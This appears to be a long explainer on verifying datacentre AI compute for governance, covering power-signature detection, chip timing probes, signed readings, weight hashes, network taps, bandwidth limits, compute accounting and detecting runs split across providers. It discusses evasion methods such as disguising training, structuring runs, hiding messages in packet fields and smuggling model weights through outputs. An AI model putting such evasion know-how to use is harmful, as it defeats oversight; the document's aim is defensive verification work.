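Putting a probe on every chip would be expensive, so a verifier might prefer to meter the whole building. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the demand of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts and warns that the size of the load does not distinguish AI from other industrial uses. A fast meter could also show thousands of chips changing their power draw together, as they do in a training run.

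Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this idea in simulation. In their model, power falls by around 30% while the chips exchange gradients, and the cycle repeats about once a second. The exact rate drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency soon fails. Their method follows the frequency as it moves:

1. Divide five minutes of readings into overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
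2. Measure how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame.
3. Find the path through the frames with the highest score, where

score = (total strength along the path − penalty × total change in frequency) ÷ number of frames

Training produces a strong signal whose frequency changes slowly, so a path that follows it scores well. In the simulated inference workload, strong frequencies appear at random, and a path that jumped between them would be penalized too heavily to score well.

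The method detected at least 96% of five-minute windows with undisguised training, using a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of windows of permitted work. A search for a fixed frequency detected 98% when the rhythm was perfectly stable, but only 59% when it drifted slightly. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over half a second or less, so a utility's 15-minute consumption records would be useless.

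Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight classes of disguise. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step hid much training from the method, concealing up to 73% of five-minute windows. Over a full day, the method still detected 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In experiments on a model with 30 million parameters, this disguise required 93% to 267% more computation for the same result. The increase for a large model could be quite different.

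The method also misses some ordinary training. It searches for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, so it might have missed the main rhythm of the Llama 3 run, whose 6-second steps repeat only 0.17 times per second. A verifier could extend the search to slower rhythms by using longer frames.

Processing a large batch of documents can also cause false alarms, because it can produce regular cycles without any training. Kimpson and colleagues wrote their own simulation of inference and have not compared it with measurements from a real data centre, so the 1% false-alarm rate depends on how accurate that simulation is. Batteries between the meter and the chips could also smooth out the cycles, and an operator might install them for the sake of the power grid. A second meter between the batteries and the chips would recover the signal.

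### Timing a chip that nobody trusts

An external probe needs access to the building. Monfared and colleagues looked for evidence a verifier could collect over a network, even if the operator had altered the chip's software and its host computer. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle and measures how long the answer takes, because a chip busy with something else answers more slowly.

The tests used three kinds of computing puzzle. One requires many parallel guesses, another a long chain of calculations that the chip can't split up, and the third large matrix multiplications. Each stresses different parts of the chip. On both a T4, an older and smaller Nvidia chip, and an H100, answers to the puzzles took longer when a language model ran at the same time. Larger models caused longer delays in most of the tests.

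In a fourth test, the verifier fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data, then asks at unpredictable times for a calculation that uses it. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer to make room for a model, the answer arrives more than 350 milliseconds late. Running a language model with 72 billion parameters pushed some of the data out and caused a clearly visible delay.

These tests can help check a claim that a chip is idle, but they can't show what a busy chip is doing. Monfared and colleagues ran them only alongside inference, not training. They set no thresholds and did not measure how often the tests give a wrong answer. The computing puzzles noticeably slow legitimate work if they run continuously. The memory test barely affects speed, but it occupies most of the chip's memory, which few paying customers would accept. A developer could still hide training in the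 remaining memory by dividing a model's training state among thousands of chips.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

All of these methods are meant to separate training from inference, but some development work mixes the two. Heim and colleagues put the stage after initial training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in a separate category called "enhancement". Experiments since then have mostly used two categories for AI work.

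Fine-tuning involves backward passes and weight updates, so a classifier can reasonably label it as training. But fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/240,000 of the European threshold. A provider that reported every job labelled as training would overwhelm the regulator with jobs this small, so the label is useful only together with an estimate of the computation.

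Reinforcement learning is harder to identify as training because most of the work is inference. By the ratios reported for the Beam model, 80% to 84% of about 10,500 chips were generating attempts and the rest were training. A classifier that examined one chip at a time would correctly label more than 8,000 of those chips as inference, so a count of only the chips labelled as training would miss most of the run.

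Whether the generating chips should count depends on the rule. The European guidelines include computation used to generate training data that is not publicly accessible, which arguably covers a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. An investigator could use flow records to find all the chips in the run, then classify the group as a whole. The generating chips also need updated copies of the parameters at intervals, whereas a service for users would normally receive a new model much less often. Nobody appears to have tested this difference as a way to recognise reinforcement learning.

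Some developers alternate between generation and training on the same chips. If generation took 80% of the time, only about a fifth of the 30-second windows would look like training, and a rule that required most windows to look like training would miss the job. A fifth is still well above the 3% of windows that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged, so a lower cut-off could work, but it would also flag more of the unusual inference programs that the classifier often gets wrong.

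Rahman and Tajdari's 867 training jobs included no reinforcement learning, and neither did Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings. The closest substitutes are jobs that alternate between training and inference. Rahman and Tajdari included a model that kept learning while it answered requests. Their original classifier labelled this as training 57% of the time, and a later version, trained on other disguises but not this one, did so every time. Kimpson's monitor detected all 188 short episodes of training during inference.

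If the operator were allowed to do reinforcement learning, the inspectors would have to include that work, with its updates, in the reference for Kimpson's method, and the monitor would then classify updates as normal. When Kimpson added ordinary training to the data used to fit the monitor, a 7% share was enough to make it miss a full fine-tuning run. An agreement that allowed reinforcement learning but limited other training would therefore need different evidence, such as a count of the updates or of the computation used to produce them.

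## Making the readings trustworthy

An outside verifier usually gets its readings from the operator it is checking, and that operator could send invented numbers, or real ones from another chip or another day. Even a highly accurate classifier would then fail to show what the chips in question were doing.

### Signed readings

Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that a chip's built-in readings need before an outside verifier can rely on them.

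First, the monitoring program has to read each value from a part of the chip that the operator's software can't change, such as protected firmware (the low-level software built into a device).

Reports also have to be signed and fresh. The chip signs each report with a secret key held in its hardware, so nobody can alter the numbers undetected on the way to the verifier. But a signature doesn't show when the chip took the readings. An operator could save a day of signed readings from ordinary inference and resend them during a training run. To prevent this, the chip also signs a new random number from the verifier each time, as in the timed location test.

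Finally, the verifier needs proof of which monitoring software is running. Without it, the operator could install a version of the classifier that labels everything as inference.

As Aarne explains in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, many processors and network chips can already prove that they are genuine and have the latest security updates. Confidential computing can also prove which code is running inside a protected area of the chip. These features provide a basis for signing reports and checking the monitoring software, but they don't by themselves guarantee that a power or activity reading reaches that software unaltered. Rahman and Tajdari leave the design of hardware that would guarantee this as an open problem. Aarne calls the existing features a patchwork and notes that governments can't require them, or write agreements about them, without precise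 standards.

An operator also has the chips in its own building. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, writes that security specialists generally expect someone with unlimited physical access to be able to defeat a chip's signing and firmware protections. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector could find later, so signed readings need occasional physical inspections to back them up.

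### Samples of model weights

Shavit proposed that chips keep evidence of the model itself, in the form of its parameters, or weights. The procedure has five steps.

1. At random moments, the firmware briefly pauses the chip and copies the part of its memory that holds its share of the weights.
2. The firmware calculates a hash of the copy. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes, and that nobody can practically turn back into the data. The firmware stores the hash where only it can write, or signs it and sends it to the verifier's server.
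3. The operator keeps the copy, along with a record of the training data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors later pick chips at random, check them for tampering and read the hashes.
5. For each hash, the operator has to produce the matching copy and show that the recorded training run would have led to it.

The weights must be copied at random moments because an operator who knew the schedule could load different weights just before each copy. The weights are useful evidence because they depend on everything that happened in the run. Even if each weight is rounded to a single bit, one chip's share has far more than 2^1,000,000 possible values, so another run would almost certainly produce different weights.

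Checking the operator's record is harder, because repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original. The verifier needs a test that uses less compute but still catches false records. Shavit considers it plausible that such tests exist, but treats them as an open research problem.

#### How many chips to inspect

If a share q of the chips holds evidence and inspectors check n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one is

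P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If 1% of the chips hold evidence, checking 300 random chips gives a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one that does. That chance is about the same whether the owner has 30,000 chips or 3 million, as long as the share is still 1%.

The share of chips that hold evidence of a training run depends on the size of the run. Suppose an owner of 100,000 H100s uses some of them for 10^25 FLOP of training in 30 days. Shavit assumes that each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, so the run needs about 3,860 chips, or 3.9% of the total. If each chip makes a copy once every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips in the run will make at least one in 30 days. About 3.7% of the owner's chips then hold evidence, and inspectors have to check 62 of the owner's chips each month for a 90% chance of finding some. Real chips run well below their peak speed, so the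 run would need more of them and be easier to find.

Small runs take many more inspections. For a run the size of GPT-3 (3.1 × 10^23 FLOP), Shavit calculates that inspectors would have to check about 24,000 of the 100,000 chips a year. For a 10^25 FLOP run anywhere in the world, with 10 million chips three times as fast as an H100, they would need to do 232,000 inspections a year. That would take 232 inspectors doing 1,000 inspections each, somewhat fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

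These numbers apply to runs that reach at least twice the legal threshold. A copy from before the threshold can't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped training there, so the evidence has to come from operations after the threshold. A verifier who wants to catch smaller violations can use half the legal threshold in the calculation instead.

The pauses could also slow the run. If each of 16,384 chips working in lockstep pauses for one copy every ten days, some chip pauses about every 53 seconds, and the others may have to wait for it. If each pause lasted one second, the run would lose about 2% of its time.

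Shavit's proposal has other gaps. The firmware has to locate the weights in memory, but different training programs put them in different places. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. Shavit also accepts that owners would have to exempt some chips until verifiers can reliably tell training from other work, such as climate modelling. The inspections would then show only that no prohibited run took place on the chips the owner had enrolled.

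### Network taps

A verifier can avoid relying on the operator's chips by installing its own equipment on the cables between them. A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya compares three places to put a tap.

| Position of the tap | What it can observe | Estimated share of data-centre cost |
|---|---|---|
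| Links to the outside world | User requests, answers, administrators' commands | About 0.01% or less |
| Storage network | Datasets read, models loaded, models saved | 0.3–0.5% |
| Network between chips | Gradients and other intermediate results | 0.2–1.5% |

The outside links are cheap to monitor because they carry little data. Cankaya estimates that 256 H100s generate about 385,000 tokens a second, and that each token takes up about 250 bytes, nearly all of it overhead. That is about 96 megabytes a second, which scales to about 600 gigabits a second for a site with 200,000 chips. Even if traffic were 100 times higher, the parts for the taps would cost about $885,000, compared with an estimated $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

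The German stock exchange already uses dozens of similar devices to record and timestamp trading traffic, and traders there may have reasons to hide what they did.

Inside the data centre, the tapping method depends on the type of cable. On an optical fibre, a passive splitter diverts some of the light to the tap and lets the rest continue. A copper cable needs active electronics that read the signal and send it on, which Cankaya expects to be costly and to require the equipment manufacturer's help. Racks such as Nvidia's NVL72 use copper for the links between their chips, so optical taps outside the rack miss that traffic. Google's largest groups of TPUs have more than 9,000 chips, and an entire frontier training run could take place inside one group without crossing a tap on the links between groups.

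#### What the taps record

The verifier can check a declared computation without seeing the content of the traffic. Each tap timestamps and hashes the content, and only the timestamp and hash go to the verifier. The operator keeps the original data. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a protected verification cluster, which repeats the computation and checks that it gives the recorded result.

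An operator could probably store all the traffic from the outside links, but not from the much busier network between chips. Taps on that network would sample traffic at random and might have to store the samples themselves.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the same sampling formula to these checks. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there is. If 0.01% are false, the verifier needs about 32,000 checks for the same chance.

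For the outside links, they also designed a gateway that neither side has to trust completely. The verifier controls the part that calculates the hashes. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave the building.

The gateway also overwrites network packet fields that can hold almost any number with random numbers, so that the operator can't hide messages in them. So that neither side controls the random numbers, each side first commits to a secret value, then both reveal their values and combine them. The gateway sends packets on a fixed schedule, which limits how much the operator can signal through their timing.

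This gateway is meant to stop the operator from secretly getting the results of training out of the building, but it would not detect the training itself. It works only if no other cable or radio link leaves the site. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, but a typical outside link carries 100 gigabits a second. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

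Others have built simpler hardware. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) report in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that Ulyssean made prototypes with physical taps in 2025, as did Amodo in 2026. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. One scheme they describe combines special-purpose hardware in each data centre with a jointly verified data centre for confidential checks.

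### Repeating the computation

Two chips can get slightly different answers from the same program because they round intermediate results. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Chips split long sums among many arithmetic units, so the order of addition can change with the hardware, the software or the number of requests handled together.

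A verifier that repeats a computation could allow for small differences in the results, but an operator could then hide information in them. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, studied an attacker who uses a model's answers to smuggle out its weights. From their results, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could still hide about 0.1 bits per token when the computation is repeated. The table shows three levels of leakage for Cankaya and colleagues' example of 200,000 chips, each generating 2,000 tokens a second. A terabyte is slightly larger than Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes per parameter.

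| Hidden information per token | Total rate | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 17 bits (no checking) | 6.8 Gbit/s | 20 minutes |
| 0.1 bits | 40 Mbit/s | 2.3 days |
| 0.001 bits | 0.4 Mbit/s | 231 days |

These are worst cases because they assume that the whole cluster is busy and the operator controls every answer. They still show that a small tolerance matters a lot on a large site.

Newer work suggests that verifiers may not need to tolerate any numerical differences when checking inference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports experiments in which the same inputs gave identical outputs once the relevant hardware and software conditions were fixed. If the operator reports those conditions, the check becomes pass or fail. According to a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches AI risk and governance,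 a verifier may not need the same chips, because software can simulate their rounding.

Training may be harder to repeat than inference, and the bit-exact experiments address only inference. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that the results of much large-scale training and inference depend on the exact hardware and its random behaviour. They also point out that matching results don't show how much computing the operator used, since it could overstate what its declared work needed. Measuring the energy used in the repeated computation would help, but Kimpson and colleagues note that energy per operation also depends on the chip, its firmware and its cooling, which may differ between the two sites.

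#### Bounding what the computation can't explain

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses imperfect matches to set a limit on hidden communication. All traffic to and from the operator's machines passes through a device that records commitments to it, which serve the same purpose as hashes. The verifier regularly picks a random output, and the operator must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted it well.

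Information theory gives a standard way to measure what is left unexplained. If the permitted computation gives a token a probability of p, the token carries

unexplained information = −log₂ p bits

A token predicted with 99% probability has about 0.014 bits of unexplained information, and one predicted with 50% probability has 1 bit. Adding these up over many tokens shows how much information the operator could have secretly sent out. The method works even when the verifier can't reproduce every answer exactly, but less accurate predictions leave more room for hidden results.

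Repeating the computation requires the model and users' data, which the operator will want to keep private. The proposal describes three ways to protect them.

- The operator repeats the computation inside an enclosure that the verifier controls.
- The verifier repeats it inside an enclosure that the operator controls.
- The operator provides a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation is correct without revealing the private data behind it.

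The proposal includes a plan for a prototype but no test results.

### Limits on bandwidth

A simpler approach is to slow the links between groups of chips. This hampers the exchange of gradients in large training runs, but copies of a model can still answer users. Scher and Thiergart proposed such limits in 2024, and Scher supervised a test that MIRI published in July 2026.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin used two rented nodes with two A100s each, joined by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. They trained two language models across both nodes, then ran text, image and video generation. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model using DiLoCo, with 500 steps between exchanges. A program on each node reported how much data passed between the nodes.

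| Work | Traffic between nodes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 GB/s on average |
| DiLoCo training | Bursts of 0.15–0.20 GB/s |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Text generation | About 10 kB/s |

A limit of 1 MB/s separated all training from all inference, apart from the initial loading of a model. DiLoCo reduced total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts still far exceeded the limit, and the monitor flagged them.

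Even if a run can be flagged, a fixed bandwidth limit may not prevent it. A limit of 1 MB/s would make ordinary training impractical, because its 10 terabytes of traffic would take about 116 days to send. The same limit could delay this DiLoCo run by little more than a day, since its 100 gigabytes would take only about 28 hours. The test did not include other low-communication methods that also compress the exchanges.

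The gap between training and inference was partly due to the setup. The text model fitted on one node, so only requests and answers had to pass between nodes. Larger models often span many nodes, and a bandwidth limit around each node would slow their inference too, so the boundary has to enclose enough chips to hold the whole model. The limit also has to rise with the number of chips inside the boundary. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 chips serving the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1 could need about 1.4 MB/s just for text entering and leaving the group.

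They list several other weaknesses. The monitoring program ran on machines that the operator would control, and they call this version "trivially spoofable". It recorded traffic only every 15 seconds and did not monitor every possible connection. The tests also used four chips and small models, a much smaller scale than a commercial cluster.

Loading a model at normal speed would exceed the limit, and at 1 MB/s a 70-billion-parameter model (140 GB) would take 39 hours to load. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional large transfers, or sending each model through a trusted server that first checks whether the operator may use it. An exception for large transfers would need careful limits because low-communication training also uses occasional large transfers, although it sends data in both directions.

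The tests did not include reinforcement learning or LoRA. A bandwidth limit might slow both much less than ordinary training, because reinforcement learning is mostly inference and LoRA exchanges little data.

Scher and Thiergart describe a different restriction, on the direction of traffic. Chips with a model's early layers could send results to chips with its later layers, but nothing could travel back. This would allow inference but block the gradients that training sends in the other direction. It would probably require custom network equipment, and they are unsure how easily an operator could get around it.

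#### Lucid Computing's design

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* applies bandwidth limits to larger groups of chips. Lucid sells verification technology, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. The paper proposes dividing a data centre into "pods", each just big enough to serve the largest permitted model. In its example, a pod is one rack of 72 Nvidia chips with 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, serving a model with 6 trillion parameters.

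Each pod could send and receive at most 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) a second. That is about 1.7 MB/s per chip, compared with 0.5 MB/s per chip in the MIRI-published test. A router would assign each request to a pod at random, and pods could not communicate directly. This would make it hard to split a model among several pods, because each pod would need to send its results to a specific other pod.

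Lucid estimates that training a model with 60 trillion parameters under these restrictions would take at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long, in large part because such a model needs 480 to 960 terabytes of memory during training, as much as 36 to 71 pods hold. The estimate comes from an appendix that Lucid says an AI system generated, and nobody has built or attacked the design. The estimate also depends heavily on the bandwidth limit. Raising the limit to 10 gigabits a second would reduce the factor to 35.

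Lucid acknowledges that network taps with repeated computation could give stronger guarantees. Its own design doesn't require matching results exactly or inspecting a model or users' data. Taps also suit more detailed rules. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that totals, such as training FLOP or the share of computing spent on training, are not enough to detect covert AI development.

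Developers would also have to change how they work. A pod could only answer requests, so a model's web searches and any programs it used would have to run elsewhere. Loading a 6-trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would take more than 13 hours at the proposed limit, unless the operator were allowed to use a faster connection.

The design offers less protection against training smaller models. Llama 3.1 405B would need about 6.5 terabytes during training, less than half of one pod's memory, so several pods could each hold a complete copy. The limits would still slow exchanges between pods, but the 350-fold estimate would not apply. Meta's training run for this model still used nearly four times the European compute threshold. Lucid's design therefore suits a ban on models much larger than today's better than a rule based on training compute.

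## Reconciling records across accounts and providers

Even a trustworthy reading covers only one aspect of a cluster's work, so an investigator has to combine several readings. The investigator works out how much computation the cluster performed, subtracts the work its users can document, and looks into whatever is left, much as an auditor looks into payments that have no receipts.

### One account for one cluster

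The procedure has six steps.

1. Calculate the cluster's capacity from the bill, and check the number of chips against the inventory.
2. Use the network map and its log of changes to list the groups of chips that could have shared a job.
3. Use flow records to find the groups that did share one, and when each job began and ended.
4. Use hardware counters to calculate the operations executed by each job and by the whole cluster.
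5. Classify each job and compare it with the customer's declaration.
6. Subtract the confirmed work from the cluster's total.

A job can't execute more operations than its chips have capacity for, so a counter total above that limit points to a mistake, such as the wrong number format or machines missing from the inventory.

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 30 days and declares one training run and one inference service.

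| Record | Finding | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Bill and inventory | 20,000 H100s for 30 days | At most 5.1 × 10^25 |
| Network layout | All the chips share one fast network | Same limit for a single job |
| Counters, whole cluster | 35% average activity | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Flow records, with counters for the job | One job on 12,000 chips for 20 days, at 40% activity | 8.2 × 10^24 |
| Classification and declaration | The job is the declared training run | 8.1 × 10^24 declared |
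| Declaration | Inference on the other chips | 7 × 10^24 declared |
| Remainder | No explanation yet | About 3 × 10^24 |

The declared training run trained a 90-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6 × P × D formula. The counters for that job agree with this figure to within about 1%, closer than an investigator could normally expect. The remainder is 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP before rounding, or 15% of everything the cluster executed.

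The remainder and the declared training run are each well below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but together they come to 1.09 × 10^25. If the unexplained work went into the same model, for instance as further training or to generate private training text, the model would be over the threshold. It would also be over if 7 × 10^24 FLOP attributed to the inference service were spent on generating training text.

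### Explaining the remainder

The remainder equals the computation of 2,700 H100s running for 30 days at 40% activity. The 12,000 chips from the training job could also have done it in just under a week, and they were free for 10 days after the job ended. An investigator should therefore first break down the counter readings by chip and by day. If the extra activity is concentrated on those 12,000 chips after day 20, flow records for the same days will show whether the chips worked as one group or many.

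Measurement error could explain part of the remainder. The counters measured both the training job and the cluster's total, so any error in the job's readings cancels out when the investigator subtracts one from the other, and only errors in the readings from the rest of the cluster matter. Pedersen and colleagues found an average counter error of 1.9 percentage points for 16-bit work on the H100. The rest of the cluster had a capacity of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so an error of that size comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the remainder. Error would explain the whole remainder only if those readings were about 9 percentage points too high. Pedersen and colleagues found average differences that large between counters and training software for some smaller jobs, so an investigator can't dismiss the possibility.

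The inference figure is probably less reliable, because it comes from the customer's own count. An operator can estimate the work as 2 × parameters × tokens. Like the training formula, this leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text. For a 70-billion-parameter model, 7 × 10^24 FLOP corresponds to 50 trillion tokens in the month. If the service executed 39% more operations than the customer declared, that would account for the entire discrepancy.

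The remainder could be larger, because the table assumes 16-bit numbers throughout and the investigator can't confirm that from the counters. If the service ran in 8-bit, its 7 × 10^24 operations would have kept the tensor cores busy for only as long as 3.5 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit. The remainder would then be 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP if the unexplained work was in 16-bit, or 1.2 × 10^25 if it was also in 8-bit. The second figure is above the European threshold on its own, so the investigator needs to determine the format early, from the service's settings or by profiling a sample of its work.

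The next table lists the likeliest explanations and the record that would best test each one.

| Possible explanation | Record to check | Finding that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiments and evaluations | Flow records | Many short jobs on separate groups of chips |
| Undeclared training run | Flow records and power readings | One large group with regular exchanges for days |
| Undercounted inference | Request logs and counters | Extra activity that follows user demand |
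| Text generated for the declared model | Storage traffic | Large volumes of output saved and later read by the training job |
| Other customers' work | Allocation records | Chips reassigned during the month |

The investigator can also rerun a sample of the declared inference from a log of its inputs and outputs, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest. This would catch an operator who invented requests to account for the remainder.

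The investigator could use the building-wide power method of Kimpson and colleagues as a check that doesn't rely on the operator's software. In this example, the declared training run would probably dominate the power readings for the first 20 days, so the method would be most useful in the last 10, when any training rhythm would come from an undeclared run.

### Does the declared work explain the chips' use?

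This kind of subtraction is central to Baker and colleagues' plan for verifying international agreements. They use "compute accounting" to mean both estimating a cluster's total compute and checking that declared work explains nearly all of it. If it does, the operator can't have used the cluster for a large undeclared job.

The comparison covers only clusters the verifier knows about. An operator could also close the gap in the example by falsely declaring 10^25 FLOP of inference instead of 7 × 10^24, so the verifier must confirm that the declared work took place, for example by rerunning random parts of it.

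Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the accounting. The last column applies them to the example, assuming every chip was in use all month.

| Method | Total use | Use explained by declared work | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient work | Chip-hours | Declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × a high utilisation) | 59%, at 50% utilisation |
| Limit repeated operations | Operations estimated from power and other sensors | Declared FLOP × the permitted ratio of executed to required operations | 84%, at a ratio of 1 |
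| Match physical patterns | Chip-hours | Chip-hours whose power or traffic fits the confirmed work | Depends on the readings |

The verifier needs the least equipment if it assumes that the declared work ran efficiently, because an electricity meter on each server is enough to count chip-hours. At an assumed 50% utilisation, the declared work should have taken 8.5 million H100-hours, but the cluster was in use for 14.4 million. Much of the difference is ordinary inefficiency. For example, the declared training run used 5.8 million hours at 40% utilisation, and the verifier would give it credit for only 4.6 million.

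The verifier picks a high utilisation figure because, with a low one, an operator could finish the declared work faster than expected and use the spare hours for something else. But a high figure may leave honest operators unable to explain all their hours. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the figure on what similar clusters have achieved and helping operators reach it, possibly with payment. They estimate that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90% across different kinds of work, so a single figure for training and inference would be very crude.

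#### Repeated operations

Counting operations avoids penalising slow work, but the verifier then has to decide how to treat recomputation. A developer who honestly repeated every forward pass would execute 10.8 × 10^24 FLOP for a declared run of 8.1 × 10^24. If the verifier made no allowance for recomputation, the extra 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP would be unexplained, and this is exactly the size of the remainder in the example.

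If the verifier instead allows full recomputation for every training run, the declared work in the example explains 99% of the total, leaving almost no remainder. Readings for each job solve this problem. The counters on the training job's 12,000 chips show about as many operations as the formula requires, so the developer can't have recomputed much, and the extra operations must have come from other jobs. An outside verifier who didn't trust the counters would need separate power readings for those chips, which would give a less precise estimate.

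A verifier shouldn't assume both maximum efficiency and no recomputation for the same training run. Baker and colleagues call these assumptions inconsistent, since the fastest way to train a large model often involves some recomputation. The verifier can combine either assumption with matching physical patterns. If an operator finds a way to exceed the assumed utilisation, the chips' power pattern may change and alert the verifier.

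An operator might also declare the same model operations more than once. Baker and colleagues treat catching these duplicates as part of checking that the declarations are accurate, not as part of the accounting.

A single power reading may also fit several workloads that involve different numbers of operations. An operator could therefore offer a plausible explanation for each server while understating the total number of operations across all of them. Baker and colleagues suggest judging the explanations together and accepting only a combination that would make reasonably efficient use of the whole cluster.

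#### When the gap remains

Small violations in a known cluster and a hidden cluster could also add up. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin, for instance by investigating each cluster at a threshold of half the legal limit, which would be 5 × 10^24 FLOP for a limit of 10^25. The remainder in the example would fall below that threshold on its own but exceed it when counted as part of the declared training run.

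If the evidence is still unclear, they propose a series of responses:

- asking the operator for clarification
- investigating the suspicious machines or staff more closely
- using checks that reveal more about the operator's work
- pausing the cluster in an extreme case
- imposing a partial penalty, so that an operator can't safely combine many ambiguous violations

Pausing all 20,000 chips would cost about $1 million a day at $2 per H100-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in another calculation. The 15% gap has several innocent explanations, so asking for the service's token counts first would be much more sensible.

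### Runs divided among accounts, providers or periods

These methods assume that the investigator can see the whole training run, which compute structuring is designed to prevent. The term "structuring" comes from banking, where criminals split large payments into smaller ones to avoid triggering anti-money-laundering reports.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a RAND study that shows why a threshold for single jobs is not enough. According to the paper's summary, RAND used a game-theoretic model to find that a developer could in theory have hidden the training of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, by splitting the 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP run into 58 separate instances of 10^22 FLOP each.

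At 35% utilisation, each instance would take about 8,000 H100-hours and cost around $16,000 at $2 an hour. A provider that reported every job of that size would report many ordinary customers. Adding up each customer's jobs would work better, and GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* says providers can do this from their normal billing records. This works only if the provider knows that the 58 instances belong to one customer.

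BLOOM is also small by the standards of current rules. A developer who split a 10^26 FLOP run into instances of the same size would need 10,000 of them, and would find it much harder to make them look unrelated. RAND's example is therefore better evidence against relying on a threshold for single jobs than evidence that a developer could hide a frontier run this way.

### Seferis and Fist's method

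Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, set out a method for finding the parts and adding them up. They make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training.
- Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, network bandwidth, external traffic and energy use without inspecting the customer's code or data.
- Providers can identify their customers.
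- Providers can share information about large jobs with each other or with a central body.
- Developers want to finish a frontier model within about 18 months.

In their last assumption, Seferis and Fist accept that no method can stop a patient developer altogether. They count the method as a success if avoiding it would make a training run take three years or more, because the resulting model would be out of date by then.

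#### Labelling each job

Each provider first gives every job one of three labels. If the customer declares that a job is training, the provider accepts this. Otherwise, it checks the job's theoretical operations, its operations per second, and the bandwidth between its nodes against fixed limits.

| Limits reached | Label |
|---|---|
| All three | Training |
| One or two | Potentially training |
| None | Non-training |

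The limit for total operations has to be well below the legal threshold, because a single job may be only a small part of a training run. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

#### Adding the jobs together

The second stage examines all of one customer's suspicious jobs over every period between the start of the earliest job and the end of the latest.

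1. Find sets of jobs that ran one after another. Add up their operations and divide by the time they took.
2. Find jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. Add up their operations in the same way.
3. Combine the sequences with the parallel jobs.
4. Mark the customer for inspection if any combination reaches the legal threshold or exceeds the limit for operations per second.

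Checking every combination of jobs soon becomes impractical, since 40 jobs have about a trillion subsets. For jobs that ran one after another, a standard scheduling algorithm can quickly find the sequence with the most operations, and the investigator can compare its total with the threshold.

Suppose a developer rents 7,800 H100s from each of three providers in turn, for 60 days each. Each provider records a capacity of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, well below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The three jobs total 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so a central body that knew they belonged to one customer would mark the customer for inspection.

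The limit on operations per second could expose this customer even without the other providers' records. Seferis and Fist want the limit to be low enough that training a frontier model below it would take three to four years. For a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the limit would be about 0.8 to 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 800 to 1,100 H100s at their 16-bit peak. Each of the three jobs runs at no less than seven times that rate, so the method works best against this form of structuring.

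The published algorithm would miss the first 60-day job once it finished, because its input lists only jobs that are running or due to run. To add up all three, providers would also have to keep records of completed jobs, probably for at least the 18 months that Seferis and Fist allow for a run.

### Too many flags, or missing parts

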